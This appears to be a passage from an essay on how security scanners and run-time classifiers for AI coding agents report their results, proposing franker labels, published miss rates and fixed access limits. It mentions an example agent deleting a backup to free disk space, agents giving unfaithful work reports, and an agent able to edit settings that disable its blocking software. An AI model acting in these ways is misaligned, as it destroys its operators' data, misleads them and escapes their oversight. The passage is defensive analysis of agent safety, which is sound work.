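The last part is a list of capabilities that the result does not justify granting. OpenClaw tells users to "always use judgment before granting sensitive access". That is sound advice, but the builder still has to work out which kinds of access the scan doesn't cover. In Ines's case, a clean scan of the add-on removed only about a tenth of the total risk, because most of the risk came from the agent's own mistakes. The scanner can't calculate that share for her, but its result can list the agent's behavior with production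 credentials as untested.

"Not checked" must also look different from "nothing found", both to people and to programs. A value such as "is_safe" can only be true or false, so a developer has to force an unfinished scan into one or the other. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub's scanners, instead sorts results into flagged, not flagged and indeterminate, and separately reports the share of skills for which each scanner gave a usable answer. A tool could use five statuses:

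| What happened | Label | Appearance | What a program should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan finished and found nothing | Nothing found in the parts checked | Plain text, no tick | Go on to the next requirement |
| The scanner could not read some files | Partly checked | Half-filled grey | List the files and ask a person |
| The scan has not run or is still running | Not checked | Empty grey outline | Treat the skill as unscanned |
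| The scanner crashed | Scan failed | Grey with a cross | Retry, then treat as unscanned |
| The scanner found a problem | Problem found | Red | Stop |

Files the scanner could not read are deliberately marked grey rather than red. An unread file is a reason to look, but a builder who sees it in red will learn to ignore red warnings. Yang, Ying and colleagues examined the findings behind wrongful blocks and traced 6% of them to scanners that could not fully inspect a skill and treated this as a sign of danger.

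### Three results, rewritten

The following rewrites are proposals that no experiment has tested. The skill, the agent and the counts are invented, but the miss rates in the skill scan are those for Cisco's scanner without a language model.

```
SKILL SCAN, BEFORE

db-helper: PASSED
No security issues found. Safe to install.

SKILL SCAN, AFTER

db-helper 2.3.1: nothing found in the parts checked

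Checked:      instructions and 4 scripts, using fixed rules
Not checked:  1 compiled file
              a package that setup.sh downloads
              what the skill does when it runs
Miss rate:    64% of malicious skills in one 2026 test,
              94% in another (see test sets)
Applies to:   version 2.3.1, scanned 4 December 2026, rules 5.1
Not a reason to grant:
              production credentials, network access,
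              longer unattended runs
```

With miss rates like these, Ines may respond to the new version by turning on the language model or reading the four scripts herself. Either would be better than trusting the word "PASSED".

A run-time classifier needs a different summary because it makes hundreds of decisions. The summary could include a limitation that Anthropic explained when it launched auto mode: the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the user's systems. The summary should be based on the log of actions rather than the agent's own account. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a programmer relied on a code comment describing behaviour that the code didn't have, and an agent's report could mislead in the same way.

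```
SESSION SUMMARY, BEFORE

Session complete. 412 actions checked, 3 threats blocked.
You were protected throughout.

SESSION SUMMARY, AFTER

412 actions. A person reviewed none of them.

Allowed by fixed rules, not judged:   260
Allowed by the classifier:            149
Blocked by the classifier:              3  (open list)

Look at these yourself:
              2 deletions outside the project folder (open)
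Miss rate:    17% of overstepping actions in one 2026 test,
              54% in another, on tasks with unstated limits
Source:       action log, 4 December 2026, classifier 3.0
Not a reason to:
              grant production credentials
              stop reviewing code changes
```

The message "3 threats blocked" can lead readers to think that there were only three threats. If all three blocks were correct, a classifier that misses 17% of threats would on average have let through about 0.6 more (3 × 0.17/0.83), and one that misses 54% would have let through about 3.5. The more a classifier blocks, the more it has probably missed, although a builder may well find a long list of blocks reassuring.

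Dashboards have the least room for words, and their parts can contradict each other. The page for ClawHub's *Secureclaw Scanner* had a banner labelling the skill suspicious above two scanner results that both read "Benign". The dashboard tile for Ines's agent, which passed 24 of the 25 tests that ran, could change as follows.

```
DASHBOARD TILE, BEFORE

Booking agent     96%     [green]

DASHBOARD TILE, AFTER

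Booking agent     1 failed, 24 passed, 6 not run     [red]

Failed:       deleted a backup to free disk space
Not run:      5 tests on a live database, 1 recovery drill
Last run:     30 November 2026, before the latest change
              to the agent
Not a reason to grant:
              production credentials
```

The old score left out the six tests that never ran. Counting them would lower it to 77%, but a manager still couldn't tell from the score that the agent had deleted a backup. If Ines fixes the failure, the tile should turn grey instead of green, because nobody has yet tried the agent on a live database.

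### Objections to franker wording

People stop reading text that never changes. A builder who scans ten skills a week will soon skip the line about production credentials, just as she would approve a fortieth permission prompt without reading it. The best remedy is to put whatever differs between scans first, such as the unread file, and to show the credentials line when she is about to grant them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking it was easy or the stakes were high. A link that opens the unread file makes checking easy, and the stakes are plainest when she is granting access, though some habituation will remain.

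Frank wording might also drive people away from a useful tool. NVIDIA's SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang, Ying and colleagues collected, and a builder who sees that verdict so often may well switch the scanner off. In the earlier example, Ines's classifier would save eight days of repairs a year, but she lost three of those days by using the agent more, an offset of 37.5%. Suppose franker wording stops this extra use entirely but makes some builders like her drop the classifier and return to their old habits. Those who keep it save eight days instead of five, and those who drop it save none, so the wording helps on average only if the share who drop it is smaller than the offset of 37.5%.

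If better wording removes the whole offset (the share of a tool's safety benefit lost because developers take less care), the gain is cancelled when the same share of users stops using the tool. If the sceptics are right that the offset is usually around 10%, a warning that makes one user in ten uninstall the tool achieves nothing. This is a good argument for calm wording. "Nothing found in the parts checked" is no more frightening than "PASSED", and tools should use red only for actual findings.

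A published miss rate can look more precise than it is. The 64% and 94% above are for the same scanner, and an attacker who has tested a skill against that scanner will get past it more often than either figure suggests. But a builder who sees no miss rate will still assume one. The developers whom Ami and colleagues interviewed assumed that a tool catches everything within its scope, which amounts to a miss rate of zero. Giving two rough figures from different tests corrects that assumption, and the gap between them shows how uncertain they are. If nobody has measured the tool, the line should read "miss rate: unknown".

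The hardest objection to reporting miss rates accurately comes from Trammell's model, in which safety work does more good when developers underestimate it. A vendor might therefore claim that its scanner misses 60% when it really misses 20%. Builders would be more cautious and suffer less damage, at least for a while. But they would also refuse access that was worth granting, and independent tests such as those of Yang, Ying and colleagues would soon expose the claim. Builders would then have reason to discount everything else the vendor tells them, including its malware warnings. At current miss rates, an accurate result already justifies a good deal of caution, so a vendor has little to gain from exaggerating.

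### Where wording is not enough

Sometimes no person reads the result. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether coding assistants verify a software package before installing it when signals about its trustworthiness are available. The assistants verified the package in 8 of 1,344 trials with a signal and in none of the 384 without one. A carefully worded scan report will probably have little effect on an agent that installs its own skills. Wording also doesn't help when a builder understands the risk but won't bear the loss, or when a company's rules grant credentials automatically after a pass.

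A clean result can also be correct for a skill that does something the builder's organisation may forbid. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, found 705 ClawHub skills that every scanner rated clean but that instruct the agent to do something many organisations forbid, such as downloading a script and immediately running it. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. None of the correct detections they checked by hand showed signs of malice. A scan of the skill cannot determine whether an agent may do this on a hotel's booking server, because that is the hotel's decision.

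The alternative is to fix some limits in advance and never relax them because of a clean result. Semgrep's *OpenClaw Security Engineer's Cheat Sheet* quotes the common advice to start with the smallest access that works, "then widen it as you gain confidence", but people can gain confidence from very little evidence. If each action has a chance p of going wrong, the chance of ten good actions in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still 5% when p is 25.9%. As Taneja and Weber point out, ten clean approvals therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about one in four at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 in a row.

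Taneja and Weber's company, Pheo, makes software that sorts agents' actions into 33 classes and blocks them by class. Actions in 13 of these classes never become automatic, however good the agent's record. In a test with 53 skills that ClawHub had cleared, the agent attempted a restricted action with 23, and the software stopped it every time. But the software failed in all three test cases that split a download and its execution into separate commands. An agent with shell access could also edit the settings that switch the software on.

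A limit is therefore stronger if the agent can't change it. Ines could give the agent a database account that can correct bookings but can't delete tables, and keep the backups under an account whose password the agent never receives. The agent couldn't get round either limit by rewording a command. She could also make the agent's production credentials expire after an hour.

These limits reduce the size of each loss, so they still help when the classifier fails. In the earlier example, production access raised Ines's loss from each failure from one day to ten, which gave an offset of 225%. If the limits hold each loss to two days, she loses four days to the two harmful actions that the classifier misses. She lost ten days before she had a classifier, so she now saves six of the possible eight, and the offset falls to 25%. Even if the classifier missed all ten harmful actions, she would lose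 20 days instead of 100.

Fixed limits may stop the agent from fixing bugs that require access Ines has ruled out. CertiK recommends sandboxes by default and separate permissions for each skill, but it also warns that people abandon a sandbox that keeps interrupting them or breaks too many skills. Ines should therefore choose a few limits that protect against her worst losses and leave the agent free elsewhere. She can revise those limits when she has evidence about the losses themselves. For example, if she has restored the whole booking database from a backup in twenty minutes, she has a reason to let the agent change more of it. She should not treat a clean scan as a reason to grant that access, although a bad scan can be a reason to refuse it.
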